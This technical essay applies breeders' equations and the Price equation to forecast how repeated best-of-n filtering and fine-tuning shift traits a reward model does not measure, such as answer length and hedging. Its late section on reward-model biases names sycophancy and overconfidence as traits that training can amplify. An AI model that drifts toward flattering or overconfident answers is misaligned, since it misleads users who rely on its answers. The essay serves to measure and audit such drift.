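# How repeated reward-ranked filtering changes traits the reward model does not measure

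## Reward-ranked filtering and selective breeding

Reward-ranked filtering trains a language model on its own highest-scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and a second model scores them. The developer then continues training the first model on the top answers, a step called fine-tuning, and the cycle repeats. The score is meant to represent quality, but it covers only some of an answer's traits. It may leave out length, tone, vocabulary and readiness to admit doubt. What happens to the traits it leaves out when the cycle is repeated many times?

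Animal and plant breeders faced the same question long before language models existed. A breeder who keeps only the tallest plants as parents gets taller plants, but other traits usually change too. In livestock, such changes have sometimes harmed the animals. Over the past century, geneticists have learned to predict these changes from a few measurable quantities, without knowing which genes are responsible. William Hill, a geneticist who worked on animal improvement, writes in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010) that much of this analysis has "unashamedly" treated heredity as a black box. It is therefore reasonable to try the same analysis on neural networks, whose workings are also largely opaque, though whether it fits them has to be tested.

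### The algorithm

The scorer is a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score meant to represent its quality. Developers often train reward models on human judgements. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web searches, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained one on about 16,000 comparisons in which people said which of two answers they preferred. The difference between two answers' scores corresponds to the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. With a one-point difference, a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The score can therefore reflect anything that influenced the judges, intended or not.

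Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out the training loop in its plainest form:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model write *n* answers to each.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when the average reward no longer rises.

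Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts in each round (one pass through the loop). The reward settled after about 15 to 18 rounds with 8 answers per prompt, and after 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers.

They also give a reason for repeating the loop instead of drawing a very large number of answers once. If rewards have an upper bound *B*, the best of *n* answers can beat the average answer by at most *B*√(ln *n* / 2) in expectation. Going from 8 answers to 32 quadruples the sampling but raises that limit by only 29 per cent. A new round starts from a better model, so the developer gains more from the same amount of sampling.

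An invented example shows what the filter does to a single prompt. Asked why bread rises, a model writes four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Words | Hedging phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 1.1 | 60 | 1 |
| C | 1.9 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 50 | 1 |

The developer keeps C, whose reward is 1.0 above the average of the four answers. C is also 30 words longer than average and contains no hedging phrase, while the average answer has one. Length and hedging are unmeasured traits here, meaning that the reward model was not built to score them. On a single prompt, C may be long by chance. But if high-scoring answers tend to be long across thousands of prompts, the answers in the training set will be longer on average than the model's ordinary output.

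Fine-tuning then trains the model on the whole of each kept answer. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines this step as minimising −log π(*y*|*x*), the negative log-probability of the answer *y* given the prompt *x*. The reward determines which answers enter the training set but does not appear in this formula, so the words that earned the score get no more weight than the other words in the answer.

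Measurements reported by Dong and colleagues show the effect on a small scale. With 8 answers per prompt, average reward rose from 0.772 to 2.180 over the whole run. Average answer length, which the reward model was not meant to score, rose by about 8 per cent, and one measure of vocabulary diversity fell from 0.597 to 0.588. The extra length probably came from the human preference data, in which preferred answers averaged 154.2 in length and rejected answers 144.3.

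But the amount of drift varied. With 32 answers per prompt, length grew by only 3 per cent, and with 8 answers and more random sampling, it hardly changed. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the model continually as rewards come in, used the same reward model but led to shorter answers than the starting model gave. So the length of a trained model's answers depends on the training method and its settings as well as on any preference for length in the data.

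### Origins and present use

Selection by reward was first used without further training of the model. Nakano and colleagues drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and showed the user the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-*n*. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for its answers after reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the model must generate 64 answers to every question.

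In 2023 several groups moved that computation into training. RAFT fine-tuned the model on its best-of-*n* answers, so that a single answer would come closer to the quality of a selected one. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar loop to machine translation, with a different filter, in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They kept every translation whose reward exceeded a cut-off, fine-tuned the model on those, then raised the cut-off and fine-tuned again before sampling new translations. The cut-off went as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the original translation data in the training mix to stop the model from drifting too far. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 to 77.8 after one batch of samples and 83.1 after a second.

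Meta used the loop on a commercial scale. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained successive versions of a chat model, collecting new human comparisons and improving the reward model as they went. They used only filtering until the fourth version, then ran PPO on top of it. They called the filtering method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the name most later work uses. They also noticed that their third version had become worse at rhyming.

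Two years later, *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web-browsing agents, described the method as widely adopted. Developers' reports support this, though the filter now often has several stages. For GLM-4.5, developers at the Chinese company Zhipu AI sampled answers from specialist models and discarded repetitive or truncated ones. They then checked the correctness of answers to objective questions and, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025), used reward models to filter answers to subjective ones. They kept rejection sampling for the successor, and *GLM-5* (2026) lists it among the sources of training data for logical reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

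*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, describes a filter between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled four answers per query, kept those whose final answer passed an automatic check, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on those answers. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead trains specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combines them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others.

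Industrial pipelines like these may filter only once or twice between other stages, but some research uses longer loops. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of how training affects factual recall, used up to 15 rounds with five answers per question. The researchers kept one correct answer at random and stopped early if accuracy on held-out questions failed to improve five times in a row. AI agents have also used the method when asked to train other models. In one case from *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent trained a small model with three rounds of rejection sampling on school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 68.0 per cent at its best checkpoint and 65.4 per cent at the end, so even the selected trait can decline if training goes on too long.

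Developers have noticed changes in unmeasured traits as well. The GLM-5 team added answers by human experts to a later reinforcement-learning stage because optimising on purely model-generated text tended to produce prose that was "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing". They give no figures, and their observation concerns reinforcement learning more than filtering. A developer who sees such a drift would want to predict how large it will be after the next round, and breeders use an equation to make this kind of prediction.

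### Selection and heritability

Suppose a breeder has a herd of ponies with an average height of 120 cm and breeds only the tallest fifth. This is truncation selection, in which every animal above a cut-off becomes a parent. ReST's filter works the same way, keeping samples whose reward is above a threshold.

Suppose the chosen parents average 127 cm, which is 7 cm above the mean of the whole herd. This difference is the selection differential, *S*. If heights in the herd have a standard deviation of 5 cm, the parents' mean is 7/5 = 1.4 standard deviations above the herd mean. Breeders call this figure the selection intensity, *i*. It has no units, so it can be used to compare selection on height with selection on milk yield or on reward.

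The foals will average less than 127 cm as adults, because some of the tall ponies owe their height to good pasture, an advantage the foals do not inherit. How much of the parents' extra height is passed on depends on heritability, *h*², the share of a trait's variance that is due to additive genetic differences. Additive gene effects are those that sum, unlike effects that depend on particular combinations of genes, which break up when two parents' genes mix. In symbols, *h*² = *V*(A)/*V*(P), where *V*(A) is the additive genetic variance and *V*(P) is the total variance.

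Hill cites heritability estimates of about 80 per cent for human height, meaning that genetic differences account for about 80 per cent of the variation in height among the people studied, not 80 per cent of any one person's height. Heritability also depends on how much the environment varies. If a herd of ponies grazed on more uneven pasture, the heritability of their height would be lower, with no change in their genes.

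The breeder's equation puts the two quantities together:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The response, *R*, is the difference between the offspring's mean and the original herd's mean. With a heritability of 0.49, *R* is 0.49 × 7, or about 3.4 cm, so the next generation averages 123.4 cm when raised under the same conditions. If heritability were zero, the next generation would look like the last no matter how strongly the breeder selected (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*, 2013).

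The equation seems to predict the next generation well and later generations less accurately. Strictly, it covers only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene variant is, and so changes the variance needed for the next prediction. To predict further ahead, geneticists usually assume infinitely many genes, each with a vanishingly small effect. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic but notes that dairy cattle breeders have relied on methods built on it for over thirty years, and milk yields have risen much as predicted. One survey of laboratory results found wide gaps between predicted and actual responses, though Hill thinks it made too little allowance for sampling error.

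### Correlated responses

Suppose the breeder never weighs the ponies. Tall ponies tend to be heavy, so the parents he picks for height will also be heavier than the herd average. Gaydos and colleagues also use height and weight to explain how selecting for height alone can shift the average weight of the animals that breed.

Whether the foals are heavier too depends on why tall ponies are heavy. If the same genes enlarge the whole animal, the extra weight passes on along with the height. If rich pasture made certain ponies both tall and heavy, it does not. The genetic correlation, *r*(G), captures this difference. It is the correlation between the inherited parts of two traits, and it runs from −1 to 1. The change that selection on one trait causes in another is the correlated response, *CR*:

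*CR* = *i* × *h*(X) × *h*(Y) × *r*(G) × *σ*(Y)

Here X is the selected trait, height, and Y is the unselected trait, weight. The intensity *i* is how strongly the breeder selects, *h*(X) and *h*(Y) are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and *r*(G) is the genetic correlation between them. *σ*(Y) is the standard deviation of weight in the herd, in kilograms, so the result is also in kilograms.

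The formula follows from the two-trait breeder's equation in LibreTexts' open textbook chapter *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, which gives the response of the second trait as *R*₂ = *V*(A,2)*β*₂ + *V*(A,1,2)*β*₁. Each *β* is the strength of selection acting directly on a trait, and *V*(A,1,2) is the additive genetic covariance of the two traits. Selection acts directly only on height (trait 1) and not on weight (trait 2), so *β*₂ is zero and the first term drops out. For truncation on height, *β*₁ equals *i*/*σ*(X). The covariance equals *r*(G) × *h*(X)*σ*(X) × *h*(Y)*σ*(Y). Multiplying the two cancels *σ*(X) and leaves *i* × *r*(G) × *h*(X) × *h*(Y)*σ*(Y).

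For the ponies, *i* is 1.4 and *h*(X) is 0.7, the square root of 0.49. If weight has a heritability of 0.36, a standard deviation of 20 kg and a genetic correlation of 0.5 with height, then *CR* = 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 20, or about 5.9 kg. Average weight rises by this much in one generation even though the breeder selects only for height. If the genetic correlation were zero, average weight would not change, and if it were negative, the ponies would get lighter as they got taller.

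An experiment on stalk-eyed flies, insects whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, shows a correlated response under controlled conditions. According to LibreTexts, the biologist Wilkinson measured 50 males in each generation and bred from the 10 with the longest eye-stalks relative to their bodies. In other lines he bred from the 10 with the shortest, and he kept two control lines without selection. He picked the females at random, so their own eye-stalks never affected whether they were chosen. After ten generations, the ratio of eye-stalk to body length was 1.29 in males from the long lines and 1.14 in males from the short lines. The females had also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, a gap a little over half the size of the males'.

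A correlated response can even run against direct selection. In an example from LibreTexts, only 15 per cent of 634 measured medium ground finches in the Galápagos survived from 1976 to 1977. Heavy birds with deep bills were more likely to survive. Once the analysis allowed for weight and bill depth, it showed weak selection for shorter bills. But bill length had a genetic correlation of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth, and the average bill in the next generation was longer, at 10.95 mm instead of 10.63 mm.

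## Describing a training loop as a breeding programme

To use the breeder's equation, a researcher needs a population, a trait to measure and some way for offspring to resemble their parents. A training loop has a counterpart for each of these:

| Breeding | Reward-ranked filtering |
|---|---|
| Individual | One answer |
| Herd | All the answers sampled in a round |
| Family | The answers to one prompt |
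| Selected trait | Reward |
| Unselected traits | Length, hedging and other unmeasured traits |
| Parent | A kept answer |
| Generation | A round |
| Genes | The model's weights, the numbers that fine-tuning adjusts |
| Pasture and upbringing | The prompt and the sampling settings |
| Control line | A copy of the model kept out of training |

In RAFT with eight answers per prompt, each round produced 16,384 answers to 2,048 prompts. In breeding terms, the answers to each prompt were a family of eight, and the 2,048 answers kept for training were the parents. The weights carry traits from one round to the next only if the developer keeps training the same model. If each round restarts from the base model, traits pass between rounds only through the kept answers.

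### Selecting per prompt or from a pool

The developer first has to decide which answers compete with each other. RAFT compares answers to the same prompt and keeps the best one, which resembles selection within families. ReST instead pools the answers to all prompts and uses a cut-off to keep the top share. This resembles mass selection, in which a breeder ranks all the animals together regardless of parentage.

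Pooling also changes which prompts the model trains on. Suppose half the prompts are about recipes and half are about medical symptoms. Rewards on each subject follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is two points higher for recipes. If the developer keeps the top quarter of the pool, about 96 per cent of the kept answers will be about recipes. Answers about symptoms usually contain more hedging, so hedging almost disappears from the training set, even if it doesn't affect the reward on either subject.

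The two-point gap may not mean anything. This kind of reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its training formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so adding two points to every recipe would leave the fit unchanged. Dong and colleagues therefore call comparison across prompts "meaningless" for such a model, though they note that pooling uses samples more efficiently where scores are comparable. In one test, they picked about a fifth of the prompts at random, added noise to their answers' rewards, and shifted all the rewards for each prompt up or down together. RAFT still performed well, because shifting every answer to a prompt equally does not change which one is best.

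A third method, between these two, is to rank all animals by how far they exceed their own family's mean. Hill, Caballero and Dempfle (1996), in *Prediction of response to selection within families*, point out that breeders use "within-family selection" for both this and taking the best of each family. In training, the third method would mean subtracting each prompt's average reward from the rewards of its answers, then ranking all the answers together. With four per family and a quarter selected, the selection intensity is 1.271, against 1.029 for taking the best of each family. Deviations from a family mean vary less than raw scores, so the predicted response to selection is only about 7 per cent greater. But prompts whose answers vary most in reward would supply more than their share of the training set.

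A filter that keeps at most one answer per prompt can still change the mix of prompts if answers must pass a test. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a model that reorders lists of candidate items. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first valid one that put the right item at the top. Only 1,940 prompts, or 32 per cent, produced such a response, and the share fell sharply as the lists grew longer, so the training set contained too few of the harder cases. Breeders have the same problem when a family rears no young.

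A developer may also choose the prompts deliberately. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested this by restricting rejection-sampling fine-tuning to prompts that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The researchers expected this to recover most of a reinforcement-learning method's 8.2-point lead. Instead, the score fell by 2.7 points on the main test and rose by 1.2 points on unfamiliar problems. Running the same evaluation on a different machine could move the main score by up to 2.3 points, so the experiment shows no clear benefit or harm. It measured accuracy, not tone or length, which a change of prompts could still affect.

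In animals, mass selection usually gives faster progress at first. Only half of the additive genetic variance lies within families of full siblings, and within-family selection, which takes the best of every family, cannot use the other half. In *Two-way within-family and mass selection for 8-week body weight*, an experiment on mice, mass selection did nearly 40 per cent better over the first nine generations. Within-family selection can catch up because it keeps every family in the breeding stock and so loses genetic variation more slowly. Dempfle (1975), in *A note on increasing the limit of selection through selection within families*, calculated that it could eventually achieve up to twice the total response of mass selection when heritability is very high and selection very intense.

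This early advantage of mass selection probably does not carry over to language models, because it depends on genetic differences between families, and one model writes the answers to every prompt. A difference in average reward between two prompts is more like a difference between litters of mice that had different amounts of milk. Hill and colleagues recommend within-family selection when siblings resemble each other largely because of a shared environment. That favours choosing the best answer to each prompt if the reward model was trained on same-prompt comparisons.

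### The realised heritability of a round

Breeders can measure realised heritability after selection by dividing the response, *R*, by the selection differential, *S*. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a ten-generation experiment on thale cress, calculated *R* as the mean of the selected line minus the mean of a control population, so that a change in growing conditions would not count as a response. A developer can use a stored copy of the old model as the control, which is easier because the copy does not change and can be run again on the same prompts.

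Suppose the developer keeps the best of four answers to each prompt, and the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The kept answers then average 1.03 above the old model's mean. If, after fine-tuning, the new model's unfiltered answers average 0.80 above that mean, the realised heritability is 0.80/1.03, or 0.78. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes heritability in the same form for image models.

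The same calculation works for any trait that the developer can measure in the old model's answers, the kept answers and the new model's answers. Here is an invented example:

| Trait | Old mean | Kept answers | New mean | *S* | *R* | *R*/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Words | 200 | 220 | 212 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Hedging phrases | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.32 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.90 |

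The developer selected only on reward, but the kept answers were also longer than average and contained less hedging, so length and hedging each have a selection differential. The new model reproduced 60 per cent of the extra length and 90 per cent of the drop in hedging.

When *S* is close to zero, the ratio *R*/*S* means little. If the kept answers are one word longer than average and the new model's answers are three words longer, the ratio is 3, perhaps entirely by chance. Reporting *R* itself is better in such cases. Realised heritabilities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 in animals too. *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference* gives 1.47 for the orange area on male guppies bred for more orange, and −0.12 for the females' mate preference, which the researchers had not selected. The second figure was not significantly different from zero.

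The ratio can also change for the same trait. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, shows that *R*/*S* is the same at every cut-off only for special distributions, such as the normal distribution. In his simulation of a million individuals with two clusters of genetic values, the realised heritability changed as he moved the cut-off. A ratio of 0.78 from keeping the best of four answers may therefore not hold when keeping the best of 64. The ratio also depends on the fine-tuning settings. For example, a learning rate of zero would make it zero for every trait.

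The results for RAFT give a rough upper limit on realised heritability. Dong and colleagues report that the first best-of-8 answers, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 (a setting that controls randomness), had an average reward of 2.48. This was 1.71 above the starting model's average, while the whole run raised the model's average by only 1.37. If the average rose throughout the run, the first round's realised heritability was at most about 0.8.

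That limit is approximate because the starting average came from a separate test configuration. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7 raised the first best-of-8 average to 3.41, so all three averages need to come from the same settings. At this temperature, the trained model scored much worse on test prompts than on training prompts. A developer who measures *R* only on the training prompts may therefore overestimate how much the model has changed on other prompts.

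### The Price equation

Realised heritability combines the effects of filtering and fine-tuning in one number. An equation named after the population geneticist George Price separates them:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the value of a trait in one of the old model's answers, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its mean from the old model to the new. *w* is the number of copies of the answer in the training set, 1 if the developer keeps it and 0 otherwise, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an old answer and the new answers that descend from it. If a prompt has one kept answer, the developer can count all the new model's answers to that prompt as descendants of the kept answer. Cov is the covariance and E the average, both over all the old answers.

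Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation by rearranging the definition of a change in a mean. In a training loop, the rearrangement amounts to adding and subtracting the mean of the kept answers:

new mean − old mean = (kept mean − old mean) + (new mean − kept mean)

The first bracket is the selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, which equals the selection differential *S*. The second is the transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*, which covers any change between the kept answers and the new model's output.

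The four answers about why bread rises had 40, 60, 90 and 50 words, and the developer kept the 90-word one. The average of *w* × *z* is 90/4, or 22.5, and *w̄* × *z̄* is 0.25 × 60, or 15. The covariance is the difference, 7.5, and dividing it by *w̄* gives a selection term of 30 words. If the new model's answers to this prompt average 80 words, the transmission term is 80 − 90, or −10, and the total change is 30 − 10, or 20 words.

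The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. If parents pass on only the genetic part of a trait, the environmental part of their advantage is lost in transmission, and the two terms add up to *h*²*S*. The Price equation also applies to a language model because it makes no assumption about genes. Frank notes that it applies to any two sets whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, even if the matching is arbitrary.

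This generality has drawn criticism. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Frank quotes, compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is true by definition but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else. The developer of a training loop can use this separation to decide where to look for the cause of a change. When answers grow longer, the filter is responsible if the increase came from keeping long answers, and fine-tuning is responsible if the kept answers were of average length. But the equation cannot predict the transmission term, which the developer has to measure.

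The selection term can also be split into selection among prompts and selection within them. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports separate selection differentials for selection among and within families of fish. Applied to the pooled recipes and symptoms, this method would attribute the whole drop in hedging to selection among prompts.

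### Where the correspondence fails

A language model's answer has no second parent, whereas a foal inherits a mixture of two parents' genes. This matters little for a single round, because Houchmandzadeh obtains the same equation for the response to selection in organisms that reproduce asexually. But it does change what can be inherited, since mating breaks up combinations of genes, while fine-tuning on whole answers can preserve combinations of traits. The difference matters more over many rounds, because recombination restores some of the variance that selection removes.

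A deeper difference is that one set of weights produces every answer in a round. Answers to the same prompt therefore differ only through random choices during sampling, whereas ponies in a herd differ partly because of their genes. In this respect the answers are like cloned plants, whose additive genetic variance is zero, so keeping the tallest does not make the next generation taller. Filtering works on a model because fine-tuning changes the weights to make the traits of the kept answers more likely, as if a pony that grew fat on rich grass had fatter foals as a result.

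The ratio *V*(A)/*V*(P) therefore has no direct counterpart in a training loop. Breeders can estimate heritability in advance from the resemblance between relatives, but a developer has to run a round, or a small trial of one, and measure the result. The Price equation still holds, since the answers can serve as the population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends it to algorithms that update a single set of parameters, where other measures of curvature replace the population covariances. Frank describes the result as a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly a particular model will inherit length or tone.

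The most serious failure is that fine-tuning generalises. It adjusts weights that all answers share, so training on recipes may also change the answers to questions about tax. Breeding from one group of ponies does not alter ponies outside the programme. The original Price equation has no place for such changes, because it requires every descendant to have an ancestor. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for descendants without one:

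Δ*z̄* = (1 − *p*) × (selection + transmission) + *p* × (mean of new answers without an ancestor − old mean)

Here *p* is the share of new answers without an ancestor. Suppose the filter kept an answer to only 32 per cent of the prompts, as in the reranking experiment, and the new model then answers every prompt. If its answers are 12 words longer than the old overall mean on prompts with a kept answer and 5 words longer on the rest, the total change is 0.32 × 12 + 0.68 × 5, or about 7 words. Almost half of that change comes from prompts with no kept answer. The developer cannot estimate this part from the selection differential and has to test the new model on prompts that were not in the training set.

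## Predicting how one round moves an unmeasured trait

After sampling and scoring a batch of answers, a developer can calculate the selection differential for length, hedging or any other trait that someone can label, before any fine-tuning. The differential is the trait's average in the kept answers minus its average in the whole batch. Multiplying it by the trait's realised heritability, taken from an earlier round or a small trial, gives a forecast of how far the trait's average will shift in the new model's answers to similar prompts. The differential depends on how strongly the filter selects on reward and how closely the trait varies with reward.

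### How strongly best-of-*n* selects

For normally distributed rewards, keeping the best of four answers gives a selection intensity of 1.03, which grows slowly as *n* rises. Sampling 64 answers instead of 4 takes sixteen times as much compute and raises the intensity to 2.34, a little more than double.

A breeder who keeps the top quarter of a large herd selects more intensely than a developer who keeps the best of every four answers. For a large pool, the selection intensity is *z*/*p*, where *p* is the share kept and *z* is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. This gives 1.27 for the top quarter. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* derives the formula.

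The gap arises because every prompt has to supply one answer. For about 32 per cent of prompts (0.75⁴), none of the four answers falls in the top quarter of what the model could have written, and the developer keeps the best of a weak group. Other prompts produce two or three top-quarter answers, but the developer keeps only one. Plant breeders who select within small families face the same problem. In *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses*, Okoye, Frisch and Herzog (2026) average the expected values of the top-ranked lines in each family of barley and wheat crosses. The same method gives an intensity of 1.14 for keeping the best two of eight answers and 1.20 for the best four of sixteen, approaching 1.27 as the groups get larger.

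| Answers per prompt, *n* | Intensity, best of *n* | Intensity, top 1/*n* of a large pool | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 3.17 |

The intensities in the table do not hold for a pass-or-fail reward. They are too high when most answers pass, because the filter cannot rank one passing answer above another. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* describes a parallel case, in which 10 per cent of pigs are damaged and a breeder selects on the damage alone. Keeping the best 5 per cent then achieves no more than keeping the best 80 per cent, and the intensity is 0.33 either way. Likewise, if 90 per cent of answers pass a test, the intensity cannot exceed 0.33, however many answers the developer samples. When few answers pass, the intensity can exceed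 the figure in the table. With a pass rate of 17 per cent, for example, it is about 2.1 at *n* = 16.

The last column of the table measures selection in a way that does not assume normal rewards. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here the kept answers and the model's ordinary output. It is the average, over kept answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely filtering has made each answer. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero. In the first round, the ordinary output is the base model's, and the divergence is

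KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this formula from reward quantiles. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile *u* between 0 and 1, while the quantile of the best of *n* answers has density *nu*^(*n*−1). Averaging log(*nu*^(*n*−1)) over that density gives the formula.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper limit. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 at *n* = 64 and keeps growing with *n*. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long answers, and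 too high when answers are a single word.

The divergence also limits how far unmeasured traits can move. Mroueh shows that average reward can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed, and the same proof applies to any normally distributed trait. At *n* = 16, no such trait can move by more than 1.92 standard deviations. Measured by divergence, best-of-*n* is a mild form of selection. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10.

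### An exact formula for the shift

A ceiling does not show which way a particular trait will move. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula that does. Let *g* be the trait's value in an answer, such as its number of words, or 1 if it contains a hedge and 0 if it does not. Let *U* be the answer's reward quantile, the probability that another answer to the same prompt scores no higher. Then

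mean of *g* in kept answers − mean of *g* in all answers = *n* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*n*−1))

The proof is short and assumes that no two answers tie for the highest reward:

1. All *n* answers have the same chance of winning. The mean of *g* among winners is therefore *n* times the average of a quantity that equals *g* when the first answer wins and 0 when it loses.
2. The first answer wins if the other *n* − 1 all score lower. Each does so with probability *U*, so the first answer wins with probability *U*^(*n*−1), and the mean of *g* among winners is *n* × E(*g* × *U*^(*n*−1)).
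3. If *g* is 1 for every answer, its mean among winners must be 1, so *n* × E(*U*^(*n*−1)) = 1. The ordinary mean E(*g*) can therefore be written as *n* × E(*g*) × E(*U*^(*n*−1)). Subtracting it from the result of step 2 leaves *n* times the covariance.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*. Here *z* is the trait, *w* = *U*^(*n*−1) is an answer's chance of being kept, and *w̄* is the average chance, which is 1/*n* because one answer in *n* is kept.

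The factor *nU*^(*n*−1) is an answer's weight in the training set relative to its weight in the model's ordinary output. At *n* = 4, an answer with the median reward has a weight of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 2.9. At *n* = 16, the median answer's weight drops to 0.0005, while an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.3 and one at the 99th has 13.8. A trait moves if it is unusually common or rare among the answers with large weights.

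Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. In a common version, training maximises reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales, where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours reward. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the shift in *g* as Cov(*g*, *e*^(*βr*)) divided by the average of *e*^(*βr*), which is again the covariance between the trait and a weight, divided by the average weight.

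Their second theorem covers weak selection. When *β* is small, *e*^(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr*, so the shift is approximately *β* × Cov(*g*, *r*), and its direction depends only on whether the trait correlates positively or negatively with reward. For a yes-or-no trait, the developer can find the direction by comparing the average reward of answers with and without it. The shift is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that have the trait. If a model almost always corrects a certain mistake, the shift is small because there are few uncorrected answers to select.

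### From a correlation to a forecast

The formula becomes simpler if rewards are normally distributed and the trait's average rises or falls in a straight line with reward. The shift is then

*ρ* × *i* × *σ*(*g*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between trait and reward, *i* is the selection intensity and *σ*(*g*) is the trait's standard deviation. Breeders use the same product when they select on one score to improve another, as in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*.

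Suppose answer length correlates with reward at 0.2. At *n* = 16, the kept answers are 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations longer than average. If the standard deviation is 60 words, that is 21 words. With a realised heritability of 0.60, the new model's answers would be about 13 words longer than the old model's.

At a correlation of 0.2, reward would explain only 4 per cent of the variation in length, and a reader comparing a few dozen answers would probably not notice the connection. Selection would still shift the average length, because it favours high-reward answers on every prompt and the random differences average out.

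For yes-or-no traits, the straight line is only an approximation. If 10 per cent of answers contain a phrase, the standard deviation is 0.3, and with the same correlation the predicted rise at *n* = 16 is about 11 percentage points. The actual rise could differ by several points, depending on how often the highest-reward answers contain the phrase.

### Measuring the covariance

The developer first has to decide which traits to label. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They also found preferences for the styles of particular language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows that training can pass such preferences on to other models. After two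 models were trained on preference labels from a reward model, their answers were longer and contained more bold text and paragraph breaks in the examples the researchers examined. A script can easily count all three.

Other candidates are harder to guess. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations of one reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them using altered versions of the answers, and grouped the rest into six suspected biases. These included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. An audit that counted only hedging words could easily miss the last of these.

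With a list of traits, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random set of prompts from the round and label each trait in all of their answers. The labeller should not see the rewards.
2. For each prompt, subtract the average reward from every answer's reward and the average trait value from every answer's trait value.
3. Multiply the two deviations for each answer, add up the products, and divide by the number of answers minus the number of prompts. This is the within-prompt covariance.
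4. Divide by the within-prompt standard deviations of the trait and the reward to get the correlation, then multiply by the intensity and the trait's standard deviation.

Step 2 removes differences between prompts. Across the pool of answers about recipes and medical symptoms, hedging and reward would have a strong negative correlation, but within each prompt they would be uncorrelated, so keeping the highest-reward answer to each prompt would leave hedging unchanged.

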